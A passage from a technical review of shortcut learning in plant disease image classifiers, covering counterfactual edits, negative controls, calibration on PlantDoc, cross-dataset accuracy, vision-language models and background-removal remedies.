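One test covers every visible lesion with healthy tissue copied from the leaf. If the classifier still predicts "late blight", it may be using a shortcut, or it may be detecting faint yellowing or a curled edge left after the edit. The test works best for diseases with distinct spots. It works less well for mosaic viruses, which mottle the whole leaf and leave little healthy tissue to copy.

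*Global Saliency* (2019) reports a cruder counterfactual test on skin photographs, some with ink marks near the lesion. The researchers kept the ink and replaced the rest of each picture, including the lesion, with the picture's average colour. An ordinary model kept its original answer for 52% of the pictures. A comparison model, trained on data in which ink was equally common in every class, switched to "Other" for 79%. The contrast suggests that the ordinary model used the ink, although the average colour could still have carried traces of the lighting.

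**Adding a lesion.** A pasted lesion carries the lighting and focus of its original photo session, and its cut edge may resemble the border of a spot. The control patch should therefore come from healthy tissue on the same diseased leaf. If that patch also makes the classifier predict "late blight", the cause is the lighting, focus or cut edge, not the lesion. If the real lesion has no effect, the classifier may need more than one spot, or other evidence in the image may outweigh the lesion.

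### How little of this exists for crops

No published study seems to have tested a trained classifier by removing lesions from crop photographs, pasting lesions onto healthy leaves, or swapping backgrounds between disease classes. Molhi and colleagues tested pictures without the leaf or without the background, but did not test leaves on backgrounds from another disease class. *Harnessing the power of diffusion models for plant disease image augmentation* already describes a way to generate artificial symptoms on healthy leaves, but uses it to enlarge training sets.

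The nearest crop example is a background edit in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023). About half of its leaf pictures show Cercospora leaf spot, and earlier research had found that ordinary models relied on the nutrient solution behind the leaves. The team replaced every background pixel in the test pictures with the training set's average colour. On these edited pictures, all but one of the training methods designed to ignore the background beat ordinary training.

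The paper calls this unsurprising, given how the team built the test. A flat colour removes any cue from the solution, but an ordinary model's training data contains no such background. Without a control, the test cannot separate the effect of losing the cue from the effect of an unfamiliar background.

### Negative-control images

A negative control is an image for which any answer about disease must be wrong. *Crop Yield Prediction for Punjab, Pakistan* tested its leaf classifier on an image of random noise, and the classifier answered "healthy" with a probability of 0.535. The paper rightly concludes that the classifier's output shouldn't be trusted on images unlike those used in training. But the classifier had only two possible answers, so a probability of 0.535 shows little preference for either. A single image also can't show whether the classifier tends to assign unfamiliar images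 to a particular class.

Wang (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in a Public Grape Disease Dataset*, used thousands of negative controls. The model is an object detector, which draws a box around each suspected symptom and gives it a disease name and a confidence score. A detector can return no boxes, but most classifiers must name a class, so Wang's results do not carry over directly to classifiers that label a whole picture. The methods are useful for both.

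The training collection had 3,288 pictures with 11,995 boxes in six disease classes. For five classes, annotators drew boxes around individual lesions, with a median area of 0.6% to 8.1% of the picture. For the sixth, mosaic virus, they mostly boxed whole leaves, with a median area of 43.2%. Mosaic virus was the rarest class, with 4.9% of the boxes, but it had the highest average precision (AP). AP ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more of the labelled objects, places its boxes accurately and raises few false alarms. Wang suspected that the detector was relying on the difference in box size.

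Wang used 5,156 field photographs of cassava, maize and tomato as negative controls. They contain no grapes, so all 12,221 of the detector's grape disease detections were false. Of these, 65.7% were "mosaic virus", more than 13 times that class's share of the training boxes. A higher confidence threshold did not solve the problem, since 1,408 photographs still had a mosaic detection with a confidence above 0.5.

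The count shows which labels the model gives unfamiliar pictures, but not why. Cassava and tomato have their own mosaic diseases with similar mottling, so some of the false detections may be responses to real mosaic symptoms on the wrong plant. Wang does not break the false detections down by crop or disease. The training pictures also included almost no healthy plants, which probably raised the number of false detections.

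### An explanation that Wang withdrew

Wang first thought that the detector reported mosaic virus whenever a picture contained a large, leaf-shaped green area, but withdrew this explanation after testing it on the negative controls. The detector reported mosaic virus in 6.5% of the pictures where the largest connected green region filled less than 5% of the frame, in 52.6% where it filled 30% to 50%, and in 30.4% where it filled more than 70%. The overall correlation was close to zero (−0.09). The false mosaic boxes were also small, with a median area of 3.8% of the picture, unlike the whole-leaf boxes used in training.

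That was right for the simple version, in which more green means more mosaic detections. But a correlation coefficient poorly summarizes a rate that rises and then falls, and an eightfold rise suggests that the green area, or something that varies with it, does matter.

### Retraining on altered data

Since no visible cue explained the detections, Wang changed the training data and retrained the detector. This counterfactual test changes a property of the dataset instead of one photograph. The main experiment shrank every mosaic virus bounding box to the central quarter of its area and left the pictures unchanged. This is reasonable for mosaic virus because the smaller box still contains mottled tissue. Another run removed the mosaic virus class entirely. A placebo run instead shrank the boxes for botrytis, a grey mould, which were the second largest.

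To save time, Wang loaded the negative controls at a quarter of their resolution for these comparisons and measured the original detector again in the same way:

| Training data | False mosaic detections | All false detections |
|---|---|---|
| Original boxes | 5,379 | 9,176 |
| Mosaic boxes shrunk | 1,805 | 5,971 |
| Mosaic class removed | 0 | 7,056 |
| Botrytis boxes shrunk (placebo) | about 2,990 | 3,956 |
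| Black rot boxes enlarged | 3,718 | 7,432 |

Shrinking the mosaic bounding boxes cut false mosaic detections by 66%, while false botrytis detections rose by 4%. Average precision for mosaic virus fell from 0.76 to 0.46. Removing the mosaic class reduced total false detections by less, because many of them were relabeled as botrytis or downy mildew.

The placebo run is a weak control because it had such a large effect. False botrytis detections fell by 84%, which Wang takes as evidence that the effect is specific to the class whose boxes change. But false mosaic detections also fell by 44%, although Wang had not changed the mosaic boxes, and the total fell further than in the main experiment.

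The 66% has another possible explanation. The detector reports a box only if its confidence is at least 0.25. If smaller boxes made mosaic virus harder to learn, the detector may have become less confident about it everywhere, including on grapes, and fewer boxes would have passed the threshold. Wang argues that greater difficulty can't explain the drop. Comparing results at thresholds that give the same detection rate for real grape mosaic would help settle this.

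The last row of the table shows the reverse manipulation. If large boxes lead the model to assign unfamiliar pictures to a class, enlarging another class's boxes should make it assign some of those pictures to that class instead. Wang chose black rot, which had the smallest boxes, and merged all its boxes in each picture into one. This raised their median area from 0.6% to 40.4% and reduced their number to 476, close to the 593 for mosaic virus.

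Before this training run finished, Wang wrote down criteria for interpreting the result. If black rot received more than 10% of the false detections and mosaic virus clearly lost some, Wang would conclude that box size determines which class receives them. If black rot received less than 2% and mosaic virus did not change, Wang would reject that idea. Black rot received none, even though the new detector found it very reliably on grapes. Wang therefore narrowed the claim to say that box size affects the number of false detections but does not determine which class receives them. It is still unknown what does. Wang suggests, but has not tested, that unfamiliar pictures go to the class whose training pictures they most resemble overall.

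Fixing the criteria in advance made the failure much harder to explain away. This safeguard is limited because Wang recorded the criteria in the project's own code, not in a public registry. The result also doesn't fit the criteria perfectly, since false mosaic detections fell by 31% when they were supposed to stay the same.

### How much changes between identical training runs

A 31% fall in the count is meaningful only if it exceeds the variation between training runs that differ only in their random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and the order of the training pictures. Wang measured this variation by training the original detector with five seeds. The AP for mosaic virus varied by 3.2% of its value between runs, far less than its 40% fall after the boxes shrank. The changes in the other five classes were within their own variation between seeds.

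Five runs are not many, and three can greatly understate the variation between seeds. For medium-sized objects, the standard deviation of AP was 0.003 over the first three seeds and 0.025 over all five.

Wang reports no such noise floor for the false detections, and trained each altered version only once. The 66% fall is probably too large to be noise, but the falls of 44% and 31% are less certain. Wang calls these two falls independent observations, but both are measured against the same run of the original detector. If that run produced unusually many false mosaic detections by chance, every altered version would seem to improve.

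The counts also depend on image processing. The original detector made 12,221 false detections at full resolution but 9,176 when the same photographs were loaded at quarter resolution, although the software scaled both versions to 640 pixels before detection. False mosaic detections fell by about a third, slightly more than in the black rot experiment.

In a similar experiment, researchers could give the training images of every disease the same mix of backgrounds, or the same range of blur, and retrain the classifier. They would need to train with several seeds on both the original and the altered data, and count errors on the same negative controls each time.

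### Counterfactuals from generative models

Some factors are too complex to edit by hand. A different time of day, for example, changes the colour of the light, the shadows and the shine on the leaf at once. A generative model can learn from examples to make such changes, and most of the recent work on this uses medical images.

Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, describe the picture as the output of a function f:

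picture = f(known factors, u)

The known factors are recorded facts, such as the patient's age and the direction of the X-ray beam, and u is everything else that makes the picture unique. The method first finds the u that fits the real picture, then changes one known factor and runs f again with the same u. The result should show the same chest under the new condition.

They tested this on classifiers for effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. In ten versions of the training data, they tied effusion more and more closely to the direction of the X-ray beam. When they changed the direction in the test pictures, the share of diagnoses that changed rose from 11% for the classifier without this bias to 47% for the most biased one. The usual accuracy measure, AUC, stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 on real pictures and did not reveal the problem. *Counterfactual Marginalisation* (2026), also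 on chest X-rays, found that a measure based on changed answers rose with the bias in most cases.

The 11% serves the same purpose as the control swap in the leaf example because it includes changes caused by imperfect editing. In a separate check, Xing and colleagues changed the beam direction and used another classifier to check whether the effusion status had stayed the same. Its prediction matched the original label in 72.6% of cases, compared with 82.7% after a change of age. Some mismatches are that classifier's mistakes, but the edit may also have altered the signs of disease.

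The method also assumes that no unrecorded factor influences both the known factors and the picture, an assumption that Xing and colleagues acknowledge real data probably violate. It can change only recorded factors. Both limitations would be a problem for crop collections, because disease stage often changes with the date and because, as with OSCAR, the suspected cue has to be recorded for every picture and vary within each disease.

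A different approach searches for a picture as similar as possible to the original that changes the classifier's answer, without anyone having to name the suspected cue. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) calls such a picture a counterfactual explanation. More than one factor may change, and someone has to judge what the change means. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) let a person or another model decide whether each generated picture had altered the true feature or something irrelevant. They note that this can expose reliance on colour or scale, which attribution maps can miss.

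One of their datasets shows ovarian follicles, whose type depends on the layers of cells inside them. Larger follicles usually belong to the more developed type, so size alone correctly classifies 82% of the pictures. The generator changed the original classifier's answer by changing the follicle's size and not its cells. The same test might expose a leaf classifier that used the colour of the paper, if the generator changed its answer from "early blight" to "late blight" by tinting the paper and leaving the spots alone.

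The results depend heavily on the choice of generator. Bender and colleagues retrained classifiers on the judged pictures and measured their average accuracy over the four combinations of class and irrelevant cue. On a simple dataset of squares, accuracy stayed at its initial 51.1% with two of the generators and rose to 88.1% and 94.5% with the other two. On tissue slides from different hospitals, only one of the four helped. If a generator finds no shortcut, it may have missed one that the classifier uses.

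A team can often test the effect of the backing sheet or the camera without image generators or editing software. It can photograph each leaf on grey paper and on black paper within a minute, or with two phones. The lesions and the correct diagnosis stay the same, and the images have no cut edges from editing. This method requires fresh leaves, so it can't be used on old image collections. Small changes in the light or the leaf's position can also still affect the classifier's prediction. Photographing each leaf twice on the same sheet with the same phone would measure that effect.

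## What happens on field photographs

Shortcuts are only one possible reason that a classifier trained on laboratory images loses accuracy on field photographs. The most detailed measurements come from Xiang, Shi and Zhu (2026), *Quantifying the reliability gap in cross-domain plant disease classification*. They trained networks on PlantVillage, tested them on PlantDoc, and recorded the networks' confidence in their wrong predictions.

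### A fall of 67.7 percentage points

Xiang and colleagues used the 21 classes that clearly matched between PlantVillage and PlantDoc. They fine-tuned all layers of a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, using 70% of the PlantVillage images in those classes. The model was 99.73% accurate on held-out PlantVillage images and 32.05% on 2,081 PlantDoc images. Ten years earlier, Mohanty and colleagues had found an accuracy of about 31% on pictures from the web.

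Xiang and colleagues call the lower figure "near-random", but guessing uniformly among 21 classes would give only 4.8%. The network's macro F1 on PlantDoc was 28.5%, whereas a model that always named one class would score below 5%. So the network learned something on PlantVillage that also works elsewhere, though this could be the shape of each crop's leaves as well as the lesions.

Xiang and colleagues describe their PlantDoc images as crops of single leaves. If so, most of the surrounding clutter was already gone, and clutter cannot explain the whole fall. But some or all of these "crops" may be whole photographs. Singh and colleagues cut 9,216 leaves out of their 2,598 photographs, whereas Xiang and colleagues started with 2,572 pictures, or about one per photograph. Xiang and colleagues traced each picture to its source by comparing small thumbnails, and concluded that no two came from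 the same photograph. However, their method allowed only one picture per photograph, so it would have given this result even if some pictures shared a source.

### What differs between the two collections

To compare the collections, Xiang and colleagues computed 17 simple measurements for every image and averaged them within each class. They expressed the differences as Cohen's d:

d = difference between the two means / standard deviation

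| Measurement | PlantDoc minus PlantVillage | d |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | +0.159 | 3.90 |
| Density of edges near the border | +0.130 | 3.33 |
| Estimated share of the picture filled by foreground | +0.276 | 2.48 |
| Variance of the Laplacian | +0.010 | 1.63 |

If two groups have bell-shaped distributions with the same spread, a cut-off halfway between their means assigns 69% of cases to the right group when d is 1 and 97% when d is 3.90.

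These values of d describe class averages, however, and averaging removes most of the variation between individual photographs. For saturation, a difference of 0.159 and a d of 3.90 imply a standard deviation of only 0.041. If the saturation of single photographs had a standard deviation of 0.16, d for photographs would be about 1, and the collections would overlap a good deal. The direction of the difference is not in doubt, because the p-value for saturation, 9.5 × 10⁻⁷, is the lowest the test can give with 21 pairs and occurs only if all 21 classes differ in the same direction.

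The foreground estimate is less reliable because it counts colourful, detailed areas as foreground. Green weeds behind a leaf would raise it too.

To examine what the network used, Xiang and colleagues compared Grad-CAM maps for four pairs of pictures, each with one PlantVillage and one PlantDoc picture of the same disease. In three pairs, the network was right about the PlantVillage picture and wrong about the PlantDoc picture, with over 99.999% confidence, and the warm area of the map moved from the lesions towards the background or the border. In the fourth pair, the network was right about both pictures, but the share of attribution in a strip along the border rose from 0.15 to 0.55.

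That rise is hard to interpret. The strip covers the outer 20% of the picture's width and height. If this means 20% on every side, the strip makes up 64% of the picture, and 0.64 of a uniform map's attribution would fall there. A leaf that fills more of the frame also extends further into the strip. In one of the three errors, the network mistook late blight on potato for late blight on tomato, so only the crop was wrong.

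*TinyCNN* reports that more than 80% of the attribution fell outside the leaf in every PlantDoc example it displays, including some leaves correctly classified as healthy. The paper presents this as the cause of the drop in accuracy, but it shows only a few examples and notes that the percentage depends on how the leaf was outlined. The maps from both papers make it plausible that the classifiers used the background in particular pictures, but they cannot show how often this causes an error.

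### Confidence that stays high

On PlantDoc, the ResNet-50 of Xiang and colleagues gave its answers an average confidence of 79.76%, though only 32.05% of them were right. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure of failure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the N answers into bins by confidence, here 15 bins, and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, where nₘ is the number of answers in bin m:

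ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.0018 on PlantVillage and 0.4771 on PlantDoc. The PlantDoc value equals the average confidence minus the overall accuracy, which is possible only if the network's confidence matched or exceeded its accuracy in every confidence bin.

Temperature scaling tries to correct this after training. It divides all class scores by a number T before turning them into probabilities:

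p(k) = exp(z(k)/T) / Σⱼ exp(z(j)/T)

If the scores of two classes differ by 4, the higher-scoring class gets a probability of 98%. If T is 1.54, that probability falls to 93%. The order of the classes stays the same, so the network's answers and accuracy do not change.

Xiang and colleagues chose the T that gave the lowest average loss on a set of labelled pictures. With PlantVillage pictures, T was 1.18, which lowered the ECE on PlantDoc only to 0.440. With 199 PlantDoc pictures, T was 1.54, and the ECE on the other PlantDoc pictures fell to about 0.365.

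The corrected network's probabilities were still of little use. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the truth (1 for the correct class, 0 for the others), so lower is better. The corrected network averaged 1.005, which is worse than the 0.952 it would have scored by giving all 21 classes the same probability.

Xiang and colleagues also tested an ensemble. They made four copies of the trained ResNet-50, trained each further on a different random sample of PlantVillage, and averaged their probabilities with those of the original. After temperature scaling, the ensemble's calibration error (ECE) was 0.063, which they attribute to the averaging. But before scaling it was 0.476, the same as for the single network, and the ensemble was scaled with a temperature of 4.10, compared with 1.54 for the single network. Perhaps the single network would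 have improved about as much with a temperature near 4. The fitting procedure may have stopped too early, but they do not examine why the two temperatures differ so much.

### Declining to answer

A well-calibrated classifier can still be unhelpful. If a classifier was right 32% of the time and its confidence was always 32%, its ECE would be zero, but a grower could not tell its right labels from its wrong ones. Selective prediction tests whether confidence separates the two. The classifier labels a picture only when its confidence exceeds a threshold, and a person handles the rest. Coverage is the share of pictures the classifier labels, and selective risk is the share of those labels that are wrong.

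With a confidence threshold meant to give 80% coverage, the ResNet-50's selective risk (its error rate on the images it classified) was 64.3%. Classifying every image would have given a risk of 67.9%, so rejecting the least confident ones hardly helped. At 50% coverage, the risk was still 59.4%.

The risk at 80% coverage mostly reflects the network's low accuracy. The network gets about 32 of every 100 pictures right, so if it answers 80 of them, at least 48 answers must be wrong, a risk of 60%, even if its confidence ranks the pictures perfectly. The risk at 50% coverage is a better measure of the confidence ranking. Perfect ranking would give a risk of 36% and random ranking 68%, and the network's confidence achieved about a quarter of the possible improvement over random ranking.

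Setting the threshold is also difficult. When Xiang and colleagues set it on PlantVillage to give 80% coverage, the network classified only 5.1% of the PlantDoc pictures, presumably because nearly all its PlantVillage predictions had a confidence close to 1. When they set it on labelled PlantDoc pictures instead, aiming for a risk of 5% to 15%, the network classified about 0.3% of the pictures (five or six out of 1,882), and the average risk was still 27%.

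Low confidence was also not a reliable sign of an unfamiliar disease. Xiang and colleagues tested the network on 490 pictures from seven PlantDoc classes that were not in its training data, so every answer it gave was wrong. A confidence threshold of 0.70 rejected 46% of these pictures, but also 38% of pictures from the familiar classes.

### Adaptation and stronger networks

Xiang and colleagues then tried to adapt the ResNet-50 in three ways, using unlabelled PlantDoc pictures. Adaptive batch normalisation uses these pictures to recompute the averages and spreads with which the network rescales its internal values. Moment matching shifts and stretches each PlantVillage feature to have the same average and spread as in PlantDoc, then trains a new final layer. The adversarial method trains the network to produce features that help identify the disease but prevent a second classifier from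 telling which collection a picture came from.

They also compared five networks that other groups had trained on general images, keeping each network fixed and training only a final layer on PlantVillage. The best was DINOv2, a vision transformer that learned from unlabelled images. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches, and each layer can combine information from any of them, however far apart.

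| Configuration | Accuracy on PlantDoc (%) | Risk at 80% coverage (%) | Lowest risk possible at that accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 32.1 | 64.3 | 59.9 |
| with adaptive batch normalisation | 34.3 | 62.3 | 57.1 |
| with moment matching | 36.6 | 59.4 | 54.3 |
| with adversarial training | 25.2 | 71.7 | 68.5 |
| Ensemble of five ResNet-50s | 31.1 | 66.2 | 61.1 |
| DINOv2 | 43.2 | 52.0 | 46.0 |
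| DINOv2 with five averaged final layers | 43.8 | 51.7 | 45.3 |

The risk stayed above 51% in every configuration. The adversarial result is not strong evidence against adversarial methods in general, because Xiang and colleagues tested only fixed features and had just 199 PlantDoc pictures to adapt to.

The five fixed networks performed almost equally well on PlantVillage, with accuracies between 98.0% and 98.7%. On PlantDoc, the two convolutional networks scored 28% and 29%, while the three transformers scored 41% to 43%.

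### How much of the fall comes from shortcuts

As a rough baseline, single convolutional networks trained on PlantDoc itself typically reach 60% to 75% accuracy there, according to *Fusing Perceptual Vision Experts with Multimodal LLMs for Explainable Plant Disease Diagnosis*. *A100* (2026), which describes a model pretrained on agricultural images, reports 64.89% on PlantDoc and 99.96% on PlantVillage. Because these networks were trained on PlantDoc images, PlantVillage's shortcuts can't explain why they misclassify about a third of PlantDoc.

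If 65% is a fair benchmark, about 35 of the 67.7 points come from PlantDoc's difficulty and about 33 from the switch between collections. Shortcuts can explain at most those 33 points, and other causes contribute to them too. This split could easily be off by ten points either way. The benchmark would probably be higher if PlantDoc had more than its roughly 2,300 training pictures, but PlantDoc may also have shortcuts of its own that raise the benchmark.

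Several other causes could contribute:

- **Wrong labels.** To explain the whole fall, about two thirds of PlantDoc's labels would have to be wrong. A network could hardly reach 65% in that case, unless the mistakes followed a pattern that it could learn. A smaller share of errors is likely, given that the people who sorted the pictures were not plant pathologists.
- **Different subjects.** Singh and colleagues removed pictures without leaves, but Hilal and colleagues report that PlantDoc still contains fruit and other plant parts, as well as watermarks. A network that has seen only leaves has no way to learn what the disease looks like on fruit.
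- **Several leaves in view.** A ResNet-50 averages its feature maps over the whole picture. If the diseased leaf fills a quarter of the frame, healthy neighbours dilute the evidence from its lesions.
- **Disease stage.** PlantVillage came largely from field trials with infected crops, and web pictures may show earlier or later symptoms. Nobody seems to have graded the stage in both collections.
- **Unfamiliar but harmless variation.** A network may recognise a lesion on a flat leaf in even light and miss it on a tilted leaf in hard sun, even if the light was never correlated with any disease in training.

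The last of these is the hardest to tell apart from a shortcut, because both cause errors when the surroundings change. The adaptation results suggest that an overall shift in the features is a small part of the problem, since correcting it recovered only 2 to 5 points. The biases in PlantVillage do not determine the outcome alone, because in the comparison of fixed networks, all five final layers learned from the same biased pictures, yet their PlantDoc accuracies differed by 15 points. Better general features might make a network less dependent on the background paper or more tolerant of sun and tilt, but the experiment does not show which.

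### A comparison that would separate the causes

A team could isolate most of these causes by photographing the same leaves repeatedly, with a laboratory diagnosis for each plant:

| Comparison | Cause it isolates |
|---|---|
| The leaf on its own disease's usual paper and on another disease's paper | Background shortcut |
| The leaf alone and with its neighbours in view | Several leaves |
| The leaf early and late in the disease, on the same paper | Disease stage |
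| PlantDoc's labels and a pathologist's labels for the same pictures | Wrong labels |

Separating shortcuts from harmless variation requires two training collections with the same leaves and the same range of background papers, lighting conditions and cameras. In one collection, each disease would have its own typical paper, lighting and camera, while in the other, researchers would assign these at random. Neither collection would include field images. The researchers would train a network on each collection and test both networks on the same field photographs.

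If the first network scored 35%, the second 50%, and a third one trained on field photographs 80%, the correlation in the training data would account for 15 percentage points and the lack of field photographs in training for another 30. No published study seems to have made this comparison for crops. Shortcuts probably contribute to the drop in accuracy on PlantDoc, but without such a study we can't say they cause most of it.

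### Convolutional networks, transformers and vision-language models

*AgriPath* (Mooraj, Pantazopoulos and Suglia, 2026) combines public datasets into AgriPath-LF16, a much larger benchmark than PlantDoc. It has 111,307 images of 16 crops and 41 diseases, and each image is tagged as coming from a laboratory or a field dataset. The experiments use a more balanced selection of 28,482 images in 65 classes.

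Mooraj and colleagues compared three types of model. The convolutional networks were ResNet-50 and the newer ConvNeXt-Tiny. CLIP and SigLIP were trained on images from the web to give each image and its caption similar internal values. The team trained a final layer on top of these two models. SmolVLM and Qwen2.5-VL are generative vision-language models, which generate text answers to questions about an image. For these, the team trained a small set of additional weights.

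Macro F1 on the field images, in per cent, by the images used for training:

| Model | Laboratory and field | Laboratory only | Field only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 69.9 | 4.3 | 73.2 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 74.6 | 6.3 | 78.8 |
| SigLIP | 72.9 | 13.5 | 75.6 |
| CLIP | 74.5 | 11.0 | 77.0 |
| SmolVLM (500 million weights) | 68.7 | 18.3 | 67.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7 billion weights) | 78.4 | 24.6 | 73.8 |

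After laboratory-only training, all six models scored between 94% and 98% on laboratory images, so the middle column shows a very large drop. Part of the drop comes from how the benchmark is built. For example, its laboratory sources cover four classes of rice, while one of its field sources covers ten. A model trained only on laboratory images gets every field-only class wrong, whatever features it uses, so the ranking of the models is more trustworthy than the size of the drop.

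When training included enough field images, the differences between the model types nearly disappeared. On 12 classes with similar numbers of laboratory and field images, the macro F1 on field images was 82.0% for the convolutional network, 79.2% for the CLIP-style model and 82.4% for the generative model. Each of these classes had at most 23 field test images, too few for such small differences to be meaningful. On eight classes that consisted mostly of laboratory images, the generative model had a clearer lead, with 76.6% against about 72% for the other two.

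In *Rethinking Plant Disease Diagnosis* (2025), Benabbas, Brahimi and colleagues tested a narrower task that avoids the missing classes. They trained convolutional networks and transformers on PlantVillage's potato pictures (early blight, late blight and healthy) and tested them on 945 field and internet photographs. They also tested CLIP, without training it on crops, by having it compare each photograph with written descriptions of the symptoms.

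| Model | Macro F1 (%) |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 30.2 |
| InceptionV3 | 32.3 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 33.7 |
| Swin-T (transformer) | 35.2 |
| Swin-S (transformer) | 52.7 |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 61.4 |
| CLIP with ViT-B/16, no crop training | 66.3 |

Uniform guessing on these photographs would give a macro F1 of about 32%, so the convolutional networks did no better than guessing on this measure. CLIP never trained on PlantVillage, so it could not have learned that dataset's shortcuts. Its lead over the networks fits the view that training on PlantVillage does harm, but CLIP may have seen some of the 281 internet photographs during its original training. CLIP did much worse on the longer list of 65 classes from Mooraj and colleagues, where its macro F1 without crop training was 14.3%.

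Benabbas and colleagues attribute the transformers' advantage to their ability to combine information from the whole picture. Size could also explain it. ViT-B/16 has 86 million weights, while Swin-T has 28 million, about as many as ResNet-50, and did only slightly better than ResNet-50. However, the smallest transformer tested by Xiang and colleagues is also about the size of ResNet-50 and was 14 points more accurate on PlantDoc, so size does not fully explain the advantage. The results are also noisy, with EfficientNet-B0 scoring between 14% and 48% depending on which part of the PlantVillage pictures it trained on.

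### Large vision-language models without crop training

General-purpose models from the large AI companies are a possible way around the problem because they need no crop photographs from the user, but they often misidentify diseases. Ranario and Earles (2025), in *Are vision-language models ready to zero-shot replace supervised classification models in agriculture?*, tested several on 26 agricultural datasets. When the models had to choose from a list of classes, Gemini 3 Pro did best, with 61.8% accuracy on the 17 disease datasets, and GPT-5 reached 60.7%. When they answered open questions about the disease and their answers had to match the labels exactly, both scored 25% or less.

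An ordinary image classifier trained separately on each dataset averaged 97.8% on disease classification. But it was tested on held-out pictures from the same dataset, where any shortcut it had learned would still work, so the comparison does not show which kind of model would do better on a new farm.

*BananaVLM* (September 2026) compared five Gemini models with a vision-language model trained further on about 800 labelled banana pictures. On pictures from outside that model's training domain, the Gemini models classified between 13% and 24% correctly, although they recognised the plant at least 93% of the time. The further-trained model classified 83.3% correctly, compared with 92.2% on pictures like those it had trained on. This drop of about nine points is far smaller than the drops between PlantVillage and PlantDoc, but the two pairs of collections may not differ by the same amount.

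Large vision-language models therefore seem to narrow the gap when they receive some training on the crop. The off-the-shelf models in these two studies did not reliably narrow it, but newer versions have since replaced some of them and may do better.

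## Changes in training meant to remove shortcuts

Most remedies for shortcuts change the training images, either hiding the suspected cue or varying it until it no longer predicts the disease. Others change the loss function or add photographs taken where growers will use the classifier. Each remedy works on only some cues.

### Removing the background

The simplest remedy is to black out everything except the leaf, both in training and in use. This removes the colour and texture of paper, soil and neighbouring plants, but keeps the leaf's outline and the lighting and blur common to photos from the same session.

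*Cross-Dataset Generalization of Bangladeshi Rice Leaf Disease Classifiers* (Paul, 2026) tests this on three collections with 5,419 images in total. Paul describes RiceLeafBD as indoor pictures on a white background, and Dhan-Shomadhan and the BRRI collection as field pictures. Training on one collection and testing on another gives six directions. For each direction, Paul trained three convolutional networks (ResNet-50, EfficientNet-B0 and MobileNetV2) with three random seeds, for 54 models in total. Paul used only the classes that both collections contain, which were brown spot and tungro for one pair of collections, healthy and tungro for another, and blast, scald and tungro for the third.

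The score was macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for each class, so a rare disease counts as much as a common one. The F1 score for a class is 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is recall.

On held-out pictures from the same collection, the networks averaged 0.719 (0.901 on RiceLeafBD, but only 0.618 and 0.638 on the field collections). On pictures from another collection, they averaged 0.436. The drop of 0.283 probably understates the problem, because the first figure appears to cover all of a collection's classes and the second only two or three. If the classes were equally common, uniform guessing would score 0.50 with two classes and 0.33 with three, or 0.44 on average over the six transfer directions. On average, the transferred networks therefore did no better than guessing, although results varied by direction (0.60 from BRRI to RiceLeafBD, but 0.37 in reverse).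 A final layer trained on fixed DINOv2 features averaged 0.451, so a stronger general-purpose network did not help here.

Paul then cut out the leaves with MobileSAM, a small general-purpose segmentation model, and repeated the 18 combinations of direction and network with two seeds. A second method used a colour threshold to separate leaf from background.

| Mask | Comparisons | Mean change in macro-F1 | Median change | p |
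|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileSAM, first seed | 18 | +0.080 | +0.076 | 0.081 |
| MobileSAM, second seed | 18 | +0.053 | +0.012 | 0.417 |
| MobileSAM, both seeds | 36 | +0.066 | +0.069 | 0.062 |
| Colour threshold, first seed | 18 | +0.040 | +0.039 | 0.325 |

The combined p-value of 0.062 is probably too low. It counts two seeds of the same network on the same data as separate evidence, and there are only six directions. Both masks brought large gains from Dhan-Shomadhan to BRRI, but results in other directions were inconsistent. Paul could not tell whether the directions differ in how much backgrounds matter or in how good the masks are. Both masking methods rely on green colour, so they may remove discoloured tissue. This could affect tungro, which turns rice leaves yellow or orange and is a class in every direction. Paul checked 60 masks by eye, but accepted partly correct ones.

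In earlier work on cucumbers in Japan, *AOP* (2019) combined leaf detection with brightness calibration and reported a 12.2% improvement in accuracy on pictures from other farms. Because the method changed both background and brightness, the gain may be due as much to the calibration as to removing the background. Nogami, Kagiwada and Iyatomi (2025) report in *Robust Plant Disease Diagnosis with Few Target-Domain Samples* that removing backgrounds had only a limited benefit in later experiments on a larger, high-resolution collection. They suggest that the leaf area also carries the characteristics of its field, as capture bias would predict.

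### Random and swapped backgrounds

Software can also paste each leaf onto a new background, so that the same background appears with many diseases. In the earlier example with two diseases, the paper's colour indicated the right disease in 90% of photographs. If the software moves two thirds of the leaves onto grey or black paper at random, the colour still matches the disease in 90% of the unchanged photographs but in only 50% of the altered ones, or 63.3% overall. The paper's weight falls from 2.20 to ln(0.633 / 0.367), about 0.55. The lesion cue keeps its weight of 1.73, so the best rule now follows the lesion whenever the two conflict. If every leaf is placed on grey or black paper at random, the paper's weight falls to zero.

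This calculation assumes that the network can't distinguish pasted backgrounds from real ones. Molhi and colleagues used equal thirds of original, leaf-only and random-noise pictures, and a network can easily distinguish black or noise from paper. It could learn to use the paper in the original pictures, where the paper predicts the disease as well as before. Pasting leaves onto real backgrounds from other classes would prevent this, provided that the edges of the leaves don't reveal the editing.

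Swapping backgrounds does not remove blur or a colour cast from the leaf, and it may even increase their influence. If a cast tints both the leaf and the paper behind it, a network may learn to detect the cast from either. Once random backgrounds replace the paper, training can reduce the loss further by using the cast on the leaf.

A generative model can weaken the correlation between background and label by adding symptoms to photographs of healthy leaves. *LeafGAN* (2020) did this for three cucumber diseases, using a separate module to tell the leaf from its background. If the original background is preserved, it appears in the training data with both a healthy and a disease label. The training and test pictures came from different farms, and Nogami and colleagues report that the method improved accuracy. They also warn that such generators produce too little variety to prepare a network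 for very different fields. A generator may leave faint traces in its pictures, which become a new shortcut if only diseased pictures contain them.

### Varying blur, colour and compression

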